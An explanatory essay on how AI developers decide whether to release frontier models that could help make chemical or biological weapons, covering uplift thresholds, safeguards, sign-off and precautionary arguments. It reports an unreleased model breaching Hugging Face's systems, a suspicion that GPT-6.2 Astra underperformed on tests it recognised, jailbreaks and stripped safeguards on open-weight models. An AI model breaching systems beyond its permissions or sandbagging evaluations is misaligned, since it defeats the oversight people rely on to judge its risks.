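# What AI developers owe the public before releasing models that could help make weapons of mass destruction

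## What is decided when a model is released

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and a small number of companies build them. Scientists use these models to design drugs and plan experiments, but some of the models may also help people make chemical or biological weapons. For now, the company that built a model largely decides whether to release it, in what form and to whom. Release here means giving anyone outside the company use of the model, from a few vetted customers to the whole public. The law has begun to influence this decision, but the company still makes it. For example, OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet rules in California and the European Union, and under it OpenAI still judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

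### Uplift, and why biology dominates

CBRN weapons are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Uplift is how much using a model increases a person's ability to cause harm. A model that repeats a textbook gives no uplift to someone who owns the textbook, but one that works out why their experiment failed may give a lot.

Any claim about uplift therefore needs a stated baseline, and developers choose different ones. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's main rulebook for severe risks, compares a model's help with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) suggests a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as the baseline for one of its thresholds. The same model shows more uplift against the earlier baseline, because the person in the comparison has weaker tools. Both companies also consider who receives the help,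 and separate help that lets a novice make a known weapon from help that lets experts or well-funded teams make a new one.

Most of the discussion is about biology because biological weapons could do more harm. A contagious pathogen, unlike a chemical agent, can spread from the people it reaches to others. OpenAI warns in its framework that a new agent that is highly lethal and spreads easily could kill millions. The company builds safeguards against both chemical and biological threats, but it prioritizes biological tests and uses their results as the indicator for both.

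Nuclear weapons could also kill on a vast scale, but a chatbot removes fewer of the obstacles to building them. The necessary expertise is classified, and a builder would need fissile material and specialised equipment. OpenAI adds that nobody can fully study this risk outside a classified setting, which limits what a company can test. Radiological weapons get the least attention of the four. OpenAI expects them to do substantially less harm than nuclear weapons and sets its research priorities accordingly.

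Biological attacks are rare, and access to information is only part of the reason. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biological and biomedical sciences a year, yet the deadliest biological attack in its modern history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. Few people with the skill want to carry out an attack. Even a group that can make a weapon may fail to use it effectively. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo made sarin, a nerve agent, and released it on the Tokyo subway. The attack killed 14 people, but might have killed hundreds or more if the cult had released the sarin competently. The concern about AI is that it could supply expertise to the few people who have the motive but lack the skill. Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biotechnology at the research organisation RAND,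 cautions that getting information out of a model is only one small step towards an attack, with technical, operational and motivational barriers all along the way.

### The dual-use problem

Knowledge is dual-use when it serves both peaceful and harmful ends. For example, scientists have been able to buy custom DNA sequences since the early 2000s for vaccine development and other basic research, and Transformer notes that someone could in theory use the same service to build a dangerous virus. A biologist who asks a model for help with such a sequence is very probably doing ordinary research. But someone with a harmful purpose could ask in the same words, and a developer that knows nothing about the customer can judge the request only by its wording.

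Refusing every such question would hinder the search for new medicines. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports laboratory tests in which proteins based on a general-purpose model's designs showed signs of binding to five targets, although specialised models helped to supply sequences and pick the candidates. These are the developer's own results, but new medicines come from work of this kind. The United Kingdom has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab which, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, is meant both to speed up work on medicines and vaccines and to ensure that AI does not help anyone build a biological weapon.

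### Forms of release, from most to least reversible

Developers decide how much access to give to a model, as well as whether to release it. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, described six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open, and argued that each involves a trade-off between concentrating power and mitigating risk. Four forms of release are enough to consider here, and they differ most in what the developer can still undo after release.

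**Internal use.** Before any release, a developer's own staff use the model. The developer can restrict it, retrain it or switch it off without affecting customers, but harm is still possible. Someone may steal the model's weights, the parameters that determine how it behaves, so Anthropic recommends that a developer's safety argument cover theft as well as ordinary use. The model may also act outside its limits. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) lists the breach among OpenAI's reasons for changing its safety practices.

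**A few vetted customers.** On 30 October 2026 OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biology and drug development, to approved organisations only. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that it has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, the company's main model at the time, with no added training. OpenAI changed only what the model will answer and who may use it. On one test of knowledge relevant to biological risk, GPT-6 Astra refused 29.2% of the questions and GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4%. Applicants must show a legitimate life-science mission, a credible use and proper control of access, and customers must have qualified people review results before they inform experiments or publications. Giving vetted people or organisations fuller use of a model in this way is called trusted access. The developer can cut off a customer or narrow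 what the model answers, but it cannot take back what customers have already learned.

**Public hosted access.** A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, and users reach it through an app or a programming interface. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) explains that this arrangement, which the researcher Shevlane named structured access, lets the developer enforce its policies, monitor use and revoke access through an interface it controls. If a safeguard turns out to be weak, the developer can repair it for everyone at once or withdraw the model. But it now has far more users to watch and knows much less about each of them. A banned user may come back under a new name. The possible safeguards in OpenAI's framework include identity checks that would stop people from doing this at scale.

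**Open weights.** Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it and modify it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 as examples, and notes that such models are not necessarily open source, since the developer may keep the training code and data private. A developer can take down its own copy, but it cannot delete the copies other people have downloaded, monitor them or enforce rules on their use. Guerra's team at RAND found that removing the safeguards from several open-weight models was trivial and cheap, and that the models were comparable in capability to frontier models. Guerra also stresses that open weights support open research and free users from dependence on a provider. Because a release cannot be undone, all the checking has to come before it. OpenAI's framework accordingly says that if the company plans to release weights,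 its testers should also try retraining the model, as an attacker could.

### How a developer reaches the decision

No single procedure binds all developers. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 is the most detailed published account of the individual steps, though Axios reported in August 2026 that the company was rewriting it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before it is released outside the company. OpenAI also says in that post that it has begun to use safety cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence and stated assumptions, that a system is safe enough for a given use.

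**Capability tests** come first. The developer's staff run automated tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses, because an attacker who got past the safeguards would have something similar. Before testing, they set a warning score for each test that signals possible danger. Whether a model reaches that score can depend on how they count refusals. On the biological-risk test mentioned above, which had a warning score of 80%, GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 78.3% when OpenAI gave no credit for refusals and 85.0% when it counted each refusal as a correct answer. OpenAI uses the second method to estimate ability that safety training may hide. It also treats any one round of tests as a lower bound on what users may later get the model to do.

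Outside specialists do some of the testing. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an exercise in which Sequitur Research measured how much of a simulated laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out alone, with three harmless organisms as stand-ins. The time for such testing is short. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, received access to the same model on 26 October, delivered first findings on 30 October and a final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model publicly on 17 November (SecureBio, *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). SecureBio found that an early version, with the outer layer of safeguards switched off, rarely refused requests for help in evading screening. In response, OpenAI supplied a version that refused all of them. The versions with full safeguards had refused such requests throughout.

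**Threat assessment** turns test results into a judgement of risk. Analysts have to ask who might attack, what that person lacks and how much of the gap the model would fill, because a test score alone doesn't show how likely an attack is. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses capability tests to estimate the yearly deaths from epidemics started by lone attackers. It compares this estimate with those of reviewers who included six subject experts and five superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction. It also says that the underlying evidence needs to improve. At OpenAI, staff draw up the threat models with advice from outside experts and government, and the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of company leaders, approves them.

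The **choice of safeguards** depends on the threats. OpenAI's framework sets out three claims that a safeguard against malicious users might support: they cannot get dangerous help from the model, monitors will catch them before they do unacceptable harm, or the people with access will not misuse it. Training a model to refuse supports the first claim. Classifiers, separate programs that read requests or answers and block dangerous ones, support the first and second. Vetting customers supports the third. The company's safety staff match each route to harm with a safeguard and record how well it works, what risk remains and what they do not know. Testers inside the company, and sometimes outside it, then try to break the safeguards.

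**Sign-off** rests with the company's leadership. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews the reports and recommends release, further tests or stronger safeguards. It also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. The leadership appoints the group's members. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, decides whether to follow the group's recommendation and may also decide without the group. A committee of the board oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

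At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make the decision. They base it on a risk report, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects part of the board. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that other developers' models already pose, the board and the Trust must both approve the report. Neither company's procedure gives outside testers or a public authority a vote.

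A developer can decide not to release a model. In its November post, OpenAI says it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

When developers launch a model, they normally publish a system card, which reports their tests and safeguards. Outsiders depend on it heavily because most of them see little of the other evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), for example, covers the model's usefulness to science, its results on tests of dangerous ability and the terms of access. Developers sometimes correct these documents later. On the day it released GPT-Rosalind-6, OpenAI lowered one of GPT-6 Astra's published biology scores from 61.6% to 59.2%, because Astra had been able to search the web during the test and the models it was compared with had not.

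**Monitoring** continues for as long as the developer hosts the model. Classifiers and other automated tools flag suspicious use, and staff review the flagged cases, investigate and close accounts. OpenAI also commits to recording, when it approves a release, the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting the risk would no longer hold. After an incident, the company checks whether the law requires it to tell the authorities.

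### Five views and three questions of fact

The procedure above deals almost entirely with the developer's own product. Anticipatory governance, which means preparing institutions and safeguards for a technology's plausible harms before they occur, is broader. For a model release, it would cover the readiness of DNA suppliers, hospitals and public health agencies as well as the model's safeguards.

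People who accept that some models may be dangerous still disagree about what the decision should weigh and what developers owe the public. There are five main views:

- Safeguards should match measured capability, so that a developer may release a stronger model once it has stronger protections.
- The developer must first prove the release safe, and doubt counts against going ahead.
- Only added risk should count against release, which makes it important what attackers can already get elsewhere.
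- Developers must help society prepare before release, because safeguards on one product cannot do everything.
- Public authorities should decide, since a company with a commercial interest should not judge a danger to everyone.

Much of the disagreement is about values, in particular who may impose a risk on whom. The rest depends on three questions of fact. The first is how much current models help a would-be attacker. If the help is slight, heavy restrictions mostly burden honest researchers. The second is whether safeguards hold against people who try to defeat them. If they fail easily, matching safeguards to a model's capabilities offers little protection. The third is whether developers keep their own rules when a competitor is about to release a model. The case for leaving the release decision with the company depends heavily on whether they do.

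## The view that safeguards should match measured capability

The largest AI developers have based their own rules on this view. The rules are if-then commitments. If a model reaches a stated level of dangerous ability, the developer puts stated protections in place before going further. OpenAI credits METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, with first proposing policies of this kind. Anthropic adopted one in September 2023, and by May 2025 Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had their own.

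### How an if-then commitment works

The developer first names a capability that could lead to disaster. OpenAI tracks a capability closely only if it meets five conditions: it could plausibly lead to harm, tests can measure it, the harm would be severe, people could not already cause that harm with older tools, and the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. Severe harm means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Help with biological and chemical weapons meets all five conditions, while help with nuclear and radiological weapons is still on OpenAI's list for further research.

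The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) presents capability as the workable compromise between limits based on risk and limits based on the computing power used in training. A developer could limit risk directly, for example by setting a maximum yearly chance that its model contributes to a mass-casualty attack, but nobody can estimate such a chance reliably. A limit on computing power would be easy to check, but computing power is a poor guide to what a model can do. The Forum is an industry body, and its paper draws on discussions among its member companies and outside biosafety experts.

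Next, the developer tests for the capability. The Forum advises companies to combine several kinds of evidence, because one test is unlikely to be conclusive. It suggests checking whether a model helps much more than other available resources with ideas, materials, design and release, and whether it can carry out biological research on its own. As OpenAI explains, a low score can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a high score doesn't prove that it has.

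The third step is to apply the protections tied to the threshold. At its High level, OpenAI must secure the model during development and have safeguards against misuse before anyone outside the company uses it. At its Critical level, it must halt further development until it has specified which protections would be enough. Anthropic ties its lower threshold to a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). These include classifiers, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the safeguards, and security controls.

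The company's leaders then sign off, and the company publishes its results in a system card.

### The case for it

Under this approach, developers apply burdensome safeguards only where there is evidence that a model needs them. In April 2025 OpenAI reported that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in biology. If the company had applied its strictest measures to those models, biologists would have faced refusals and identity checks for little gain in safety.

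People who disagree about how soon models will become dangerous can also accept the same rule. Someone who doubts that models will ever reach the threshold expects the promise to require very little, and someone who is worried gets protections that take effect when models become dangerous.

A public threshold can also push a company to prepare safeguards before it needs them. According to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025), OpenAI executives expected some successors of its o3 model to reach the High level, and the company was already increasing its testing and adding precautions. Anthropic counts this kind of pressure among the past successes of its own policy. These are the companies' own accounts, and nobody can say what they would have done without thresholds, but OpenAI did begin preparing before it had a model rated High.

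Developers can also reuse their voluntary thresholds in the documents they write to comply with the law. The framework OpenAI wrote for California and the European Union has three tiers for CBRN risk, and the upper two repeat the wording of its High and Critical thresholds almost exactly.

### Where the companies draw the line

The Forum found slight variations on one core threshold in its members' frameworks, which it calls the "non-expert uplift" threshold because it concerns help for people with little scientific training. Anthropic's version is known as CB-1, although its policy doesn't use that label.

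| Threshold | Who gets the help | How much help | Compared with what | To do what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum, shared threshold (May 2025) | People or groups with limited scientific expertise | "Significantly" enables them | Other available resources | Obtain, produce or deploy biological threats |
| Anthropic, CB-1 (July 2026) | People or groups with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | "Significantly" helps them | Not stated | Create or obtain, and deploy, chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage |
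| OpenAI, High (April 2025) | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | "Meaningful" assistance | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 | Create known biological or chemical threats |
| Google DeepMind (version 2.0, as of May 2025) | An actor with few resources | "Significantly" assists, with a "substantial" increase in ability | Not stated | Use dual-use scientific protocols in a way that makes a mass-casualty event easier to cause |

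Google DeepMind has revised its framework since the version in the table.

Small differences in wording could matter. OpenAI's High threshold covers creating a threat, while Anthropic's CB-1 threshold covers creating or obtaining a weapon and also deploying it. On a literal reading, a model that was very good at helping novices produce weapons but poor at helping them deploy those weapons would reach High but not CB-1. Anthropic's May 2025 wording was broader because it covered obtaining, producing *or* deploying weapons.

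The companies agree less about help for experts. A model crosses CB-2, Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, if it can replace scarce human expertise. A team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs of leading universities must be able to use the model to design and deploy a new agent without recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, whom it would otherwise need. The agent must also be capable of harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic last revised this definition in May 2026. A year earlier, the corresponding threshold concerned substantial help to the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states.

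A model can reach OpenAI's Critical level in two ways. It may enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to a new agent in the most serious category used by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Or, once connected to laboratory equipment, it may complete the whole process of making a regulated or new biological threat without human help. CB-2 has no equivalent to the second way, because the second way covers known agents and depends on automation. One company could therefore declare that its model had crossed its higher threshold while the other, with a very similar model, did not.

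OpenAI's levels may change with the rewrite of its framework announced in August 2026. Axios reported that OpenAI was rewriting the document, which mostly dates to 2023, because models were approaching or reaching its critical levels. No new version had appeared by 4 December 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, which on 1 September named GPT-6 Astra the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, links to the framework of April 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, still sorts its biological tests by whether they are for High or Critical. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* mentions work on a different framework, which concerns safety documents for training runs.

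### How much turns on "significant"

Every threshold in the table depends on an adjective or adverb of degree. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that "significant" is ambiguous, and that companies' standards are hard to compare because each developer must judge for itself what the word means. It suggests that the companies should agree on a meaning.

Suppose that 2 in 100 untrained people who attempt a dangerous laboratory task would succeed without a model, and 4 in 100 would succeed with one. Without misreporting anything, a developer could call that uplift significant because the success rate doubled, or insignificant because 96 in 100 people still fail. The effect also depends on how many people try. If ten people a year do, the model adds an average of one success every five years. If a thousand do, it adds twenty a year. None of the thresholds specifies which of these quantities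 "significant" refers to.

OpenAI's legal framework gives examples for each tier. A model in the lowest CBRN tier may offer experts "minor uplift", and its abilities may include step-by-step guidance with specific parameters and help with common failures. A model in the next tier gives novices "meaningful" assistance, including successful troubleshooting and detailed information like a subject expert's. Many real answers would fit either description, so the examples help only a little in telling the tiers apart. The legal framework also covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident, while the company's *Preparedness Framework* sets the level of harm at thousands of deaths.

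The meaning of a capability measurement also depends on the baseline. If a developer compares each model with whatever is available at the time, the baseline improves along with the models, so each release may look like a small step even as the total help available to an attacker keeps growing. The Forum sees avoiding this problem as the advantage of a fixed baseline year, such as 2021 or 2023, but warns that a fixed year may be too inflexible in the long run. It leaves the choice open.

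The "then" half of the commitment is also vague, because OpenAI must "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it releases a model at the High level. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised stronger requirements for what this means in practice. A critical commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, credits the new version with clearer thinking about how tests and safeguards fit together. But it objects that the sections on safeguards mostly give no level of assurance, so the document is not much of a commitment. The objection seems fair, because a company that promises strong safeguards at a certain level of danger commits to little if it also decides what counts as that level and what counts as strong.

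### Claude Opus 4: acting on doubt

Anthropic had to apply such a threshold to an unclear case in May 2025, when it was preparing to release Claude Opus 4, its most capable model at the time. The threshold then in force, CBRN-3, concerned whether a model could significantly help people with a basic scientific background make weapons of mass destruction. Testers had to compare what an attacker could achieve with full access to the model with what the same attacker could achieve using the online resources of 2023. They were to assume that the attacker had funding and up to a year, but started with no specialist knowledge.

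Since October 2024, Anthropic's policy had also required staff to make an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from a threshold. If they could not, the company would act as though the model had crossed it.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, it said it had not determined whether the model had definitely passed the threshold. But the model's knowledge and abilities in this area had improved enough that the company could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for its earlier models. It therefore released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released the same day, kept the lighter standard.

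Anthropic chose these protections because it was mainly concerned that large numbers of people might gain access to an unguarded model. It thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, which gets past the safeguards on many different requests, than through theft of the weights. Eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed the security part of the standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders.

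The case supports the claim that thresholds make companies prepare, since the protections were ready when the company needed them. Nobody first had to prove that the model was dangerous, which would have been slow and perhaps impossible before an attack. But doubt about the danger affected only the safeguards, not the decision to release. Under this approach, a company that cannot rule out a danger may still release the model if it judges the matching protections good enough. Anyone who thinks developers should first prove a release safe would find that inadequate.

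OpenAI soon made a similar choice. In July 2025 it launched ChatGPT agent, a product that carries out tasks on a user's behalf. Its system card, *ChatGPT agent*, reports no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but OpenAI treated the launch as High capability as a precaution. OpenAI's legal framework now says the company has done this when it could not rule out that a model had reached a new threshold.

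### What a risk report must contain

Anthropic has since moved away from fixed lists of protections, which it says it found too rigid for future capability levels. It now prefers to describe the kind of argument a developer should be able to make. At CB-1, for example, a developer should make a strong case that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly" more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing its weights.

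Anthropic makes its own argument in risk reports, which it publishes every three to six months. A report covers all the models that the company has released publicly and some that only its staff use. It must set out:

- which threats the company considered, and why;
- the evidence about what each model can do and how it behaves;
- the protections in place and how well they work;
- the risk that remains from each threat and overall, including whether the company believes that a model has crossed a threshold;
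- a risk-benefit determination, which explains whether the company believes that the benefits justify the risks, and if so why;
- plans for monitoring and reducing the risks;
- what has changed since the last report, including cases in which the company departed from the protections it had described or missed its published safety goals.

If the company relies partly on the argument that other developers' models pose similar risks anyway, it must add an analysis of its competitors and of the benefits of going ahead.

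The risk-benefit determination involves more than testing a model's capability. A model may speed up the search for vaccines and also raise the chance of an attack, and the report must state whether the benefit justifies the risk. The policy gives no method for weighing them. It doesn't say how to compare likely benefits to many patients with a small chance of a very large disaster, or whether to give different weight to people who bear the risk but gain little. Anthropic admits that developers may differ widely on what makes a good risk assessment.

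Anthropic's experts draft the report, and other staff look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then approve it, as do the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust in the cases described earlier. At least 200 employees receive the full text. The public gets a version with some passages removed, and Anthropic must disclose the removals.

Anthropic must arrange an outside review only if the public version of a report omits important information and the report covers a "highly capable" model, which the policy defines by the ability to automate AI research. A model could therefore cross CB-2, the threshold for novel biological weapons, without triggering this requirement. The Trust can ask for a review in any case. Reviewers may publish their disagreements, but they cannot stop a release.

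Risk reports also don't come out with every model, but when Anthropic releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it must publish a separate analysis of that model's risks.

At CB-2, the protections that Anthropic plans for itself fall short of those it believes the capability calls for. It plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses, and to share its findings about the most worrying threats with policymakers. For the whole industry, its policy recommends safeguards strong enough that even a well-funded team would be unlikely to defeat them reliably or to misuse stolen weights. For security, this would probably mean the second-highest of RAND's five levels. Anthropic says it cannot commit to the recommendations on its own while competitors do not follow them.

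### Gradual progress and thin evidence

If-then commitments work best when a dangerous ability appears suddenly and tests detect it. Biological capability doesn't seem to develop that way. SecureBio assessed GPT-6.2 Astra and found a mix of gains and losses compared with earlier models, with no distinct step up. When each model differs only slightly from the last, no single release clearly crosses the threshold.

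A rule for doubtful cases helps when models first reach a capability threshold, but it does little afterwards. OpenAI placed ChatGPT agent at High in July 2025 because it could not rule that level out. It gave GPT-6.2 Astra the same label in November 2026, after sixteen months of rapid progress. High now covers both a product that may not have reached the threshold and a model that may be well beyond it. OpenAI has since strengthened its safeguards and describes those for GPT-6.2 as its strongest yet, but the definition of High did not require it to keep strengthening them as capability rose.

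The tests that might show whether a model has reached Critical, the next level above High, have given conflicting results. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the AI commentator thezvi, reviews the results in the system card. OpenAI's biological tests showed slight declines at the High level and small net progress at the Critical level. Sequitur Research found large improvements. SecureBio found some improvements and some declines, and two leading experts thought the model was weak overall at coming up with threats. thezvi thinks the model probably doesn't belong at Critical but is not confident of that.

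He suspects that the model recognised the tests and did less well than it could have. OpenAI reported more signs of test awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, but deliberate underperformance is his inference. Among other explanations, the tests may measure different things. The possibility is still a serious problem for this approach, because a low score can rule out danger only if the model was doing its best. Under OpenAI's framework, staff should either find a way to draw out the model's full ability or assume a cautious upper estimate.

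Outsiders can check little of this reasoning in advance. Anthropic says in its policy that it cannot yet give much detail about which tests will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. Its earliest policy relied on tests specified beforehand. The company dropped them in 2024 because they might miss new risks or indicate danger too early, and because its best tests were changing too often for the board to approve each one. OpenAI sets warning scores before it tests, but makes the final decision by a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. The Frontier Model Forum says it is still unclear which combination of evidence is enough. There are good reasons for flexibility in such a young field, but it means the public often learns what standard a company applied only when the company announces that a model has met it.

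The protections for the highest level are also unfinished. In 2025 OpenAI's framework listed no safeguards for a model at Critical in biology, and only required the company to stop until it had specified some. In the November system card, as quoted by thezvi, OpenAI says that it is "beginning to prepare" for crossing that threshold and is developing four scenarios to guide its safeguards. The threshold may be prompting this work in time, or the work may be late. It is hard to tell which because test results conflict on how close the models are to Critical.

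### Intermediate warning levels

One proposed remedy is to add levels between the existing thresholds. A developer whose model reached one of these levels would have to take a step short of the full restrictions, such as commissioning more outside tests or finishing the safeguards for the next threshold.

This proposal has precedents. OpenAI's first framework had four levels, Low, Medium, High and Critical, but the April 2025 version kept only the upper two. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the change, argues that the lower levels gave people a useful scale for comparing models and asking how dangerous each step was. Microsoft had a Medium level in May 2025, for models that give an expert some help with a known CBRN threat. Anthropic tried something even closer to the proposal in 2024, though for a different danger. It turned its threshold for models that can copy themselves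 and survive without human help into a "checkpoint". A model that reached it would not automatically need stronger safeguards, but Anthropic would test the model further and prepare those safeguards faster.

The commentary on OpenAI's framework also gives the obvious argument for dropping the lower levels. Every decent model would be rated at least Medium, and everyone had agreed that Medium models were fit for release, so the label changed nothing. This argument applies to levels that impose no duties, but much less to a level above High that required the company to act.

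Measurement is a harder problem. If good testers cannot agree whether GPT-6.2 Astra is much more capable than its predecessor, they are unlikely to agree on which of several narrower capability levels it has reached. Anthropic had a similar difficulty with the safety buffer between the model under test and the threshold. Its first policy set a sixfold margin, but the company removed the figure in 2024 because the science of testing was not mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be. Each new level would also need its own definition, which would probably rely on another imprecise term like "significant". And a company might come to find it reassuring that a model had not yet reached the next level.

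How much these objections matter depends on what a warning level requires. If it restricted users, a false alarm would burden honest researchers, and the company would have a reason to dispute every borderline result. If it required only outside testing and early work on safeguards, a false alarm would take some staff time and perhaps cause a short delay, while a missed warning could leave a company with a Critical model and no protections ready for it. A rough warning level therefore seems worth having in biology, even if testers sometimes get it wrong. The best warning levels would describe something testers can observe, such as how much of a laboratory workflow a model completes alone with harmless organisms, which Sequitur Research has already begun to measure.

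## The view that the developer must first prove the release safe

When Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached a dangerous level of capability, it released the model with stronger protections. On a stricter view, that doubt should also have counted against the release. When a mistake could kill very many people, this view requires the company creating the risk to show that the release is safe enough, even if nobody has shown that the model is dangerous. A company that cannot do so has to wait.

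*Affirmative safety* (2024) points out that high-risk industries with mature risk management already place the burden of proof on the developer or manufacturer. *Shifting the burden of proof*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares AI models with medicines. A drug company does the research, reports the risks and waits for approval from the US Food and Drug Administration, which doesn't rely on auditors to find out whether a new drug is dangerous. The post also argues that AI companies are better placed than outside auditors to produce the evidence, because they probably have more money, expertise and access to their models.

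The view draws on the precautionary principle, which has weaker and stronger versions. *Gain-of-Function Research* (Selgelid, 2016) compares them. The US National Institutes of Health commissioned this ethical analysis of experiments that make pathogens spread more easily or cause worse disease. The weak version, from the Rio Declaration on the environment, holds that a lack of full certainty is no reason to delay cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The strongest version forbids any action that poses a serious danger of unknown likelihood. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein's version falls between these two and applies only to catastrophes that are more than a remote possibility. The demand for proof before release is most plausible in this middle form.

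### The moral argument

The argument has four premises:

1. The developer can foresee that someone may misuse the model.
2. The developer can reduce the danger.
3. The people at risk have not agreed to bear it.
4. Nobody can undo the harm.

In *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility*, Trusilo and Danks (2024) argue that developers are responsible for outcomes they could reasonably have foreseen as well as those they intended. A company that tests whether its models can help with weapons, and has a written threshold for such help, cannot claim that it did not foresee misuse.

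People are normally to blame only for what they had the power to prevent. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026), which concerns AI tools for testing computer security by attacking it, asks whether toolmakers have that power when even the best safeguards are unreliable. It suggests discussing proportionate limits on access that would last until reliable controls exist or defenders are better prepared. Weak safeguards don't excuse a developer, because it can still limit the release or withhold the model.

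Consent to risk cannot be an absolute requirement, since everyone who drives a car puts strangers at some risk without asking them. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, whose work Selgelid discusses, argues that people have a right not to be exposed to risk, and that others may override it only within a fair system of risk-taking that benefits the person exposed. A model release could fail this test, because someone in a country with weak hospitals and little access to the model would face the danger of a pandemic and get few of the model's benefits.

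Releasing a model too early could cause deaths, which are irreversible, and a company cannot recall a model after publishing its weights. If the company waits too long instead, it can still release the model later.

Developers must take care because they can foresee the danger and control the release. That doesn't determine what should happen when the evidence is inconclusive. The case for putting the burden of proof on the developer rests mainly on consent and irreversibility, because the company would otherwise be risking the lives of people who haven't agreed to it, through a release it cannot undo.

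### Due care and the attacker's guilt

Biologists have long debated what scientists owe the public when others could misuse their research. *Taking due care* (2008) considers six proposed duties for life scientists. It rejects the duties to prevent bioterrorism and to respond to it as beyond scientists' responsibility. It finds it more reasonable to expect scientists to consider the harmful implications of their work, limit access to sensitive material and knowledge, and report suspicious activity. The close equivalents for AI developers are testing models' capabilities, controlling access and monitoring users.

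This duty covers harm that is foreseeable and "highly probable". A mass-casualty attack with a model's help is foreseeable, but few people would call it highly probable in any given year, so due care in this sense doesn't require proof of safety before release. Selgelid quotes a precautionary principle for the life sciences, by Frida Kuhlau and colleagues, that requires less certainty. It obliges scientists to take precautions wherever there is "serious and credible concern" about a threat to health or security.

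Some people reply that the attacker alone is to blame, because the developer only supplied a general tool and someone else chose to kill. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) suggests that AI developers might use a similar legal defence, that an intervening act breaks the chain of causation. Scientists have made the related claim that they may make scientific decisions without morally appraising the likely uses of the knowledge, a view that Douglas (2014) calls "scientific isolationism" in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*.

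But the attacker's guilt doesn't rule out blaming others. An attacker can be fully guilty of murder while a supplier who ignored clear warnings is guilty of carelessness. Selgelid reports the philosopher Suzanne Uniacke's view that scientists bear responsibility for harms they both foresee and enable, even when someone else commits them. *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* examined eight codes of conduct for scientists and found that many include a duty to prevent or minimise harm from research, including malicious misuse by others.

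A sensible limit on the developer's responsibility is what it could foresee and control. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* describes a broader theory, by the philosopher Luciano Floridi, that by default assigns full responsibility to everyone who contributed to an outcome, whatever they intended. That goes too far, because the company that sold the attacker a laptop might also be fully responsible. The developer owes the public serious precautions, but it cannot guarantee that nobody will ever misuse the model.

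### How a safety case for a biological threat works

A developer can meet its burden of proof with a safety case, but only for the use the case covers, so a case for vetted customers doesn't justify a public release. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two kinds of argument. The simpler is that the model lacks the ability to cause serious harm. When tests no longer support that, the developer has to argue that its safeguards are good enough.

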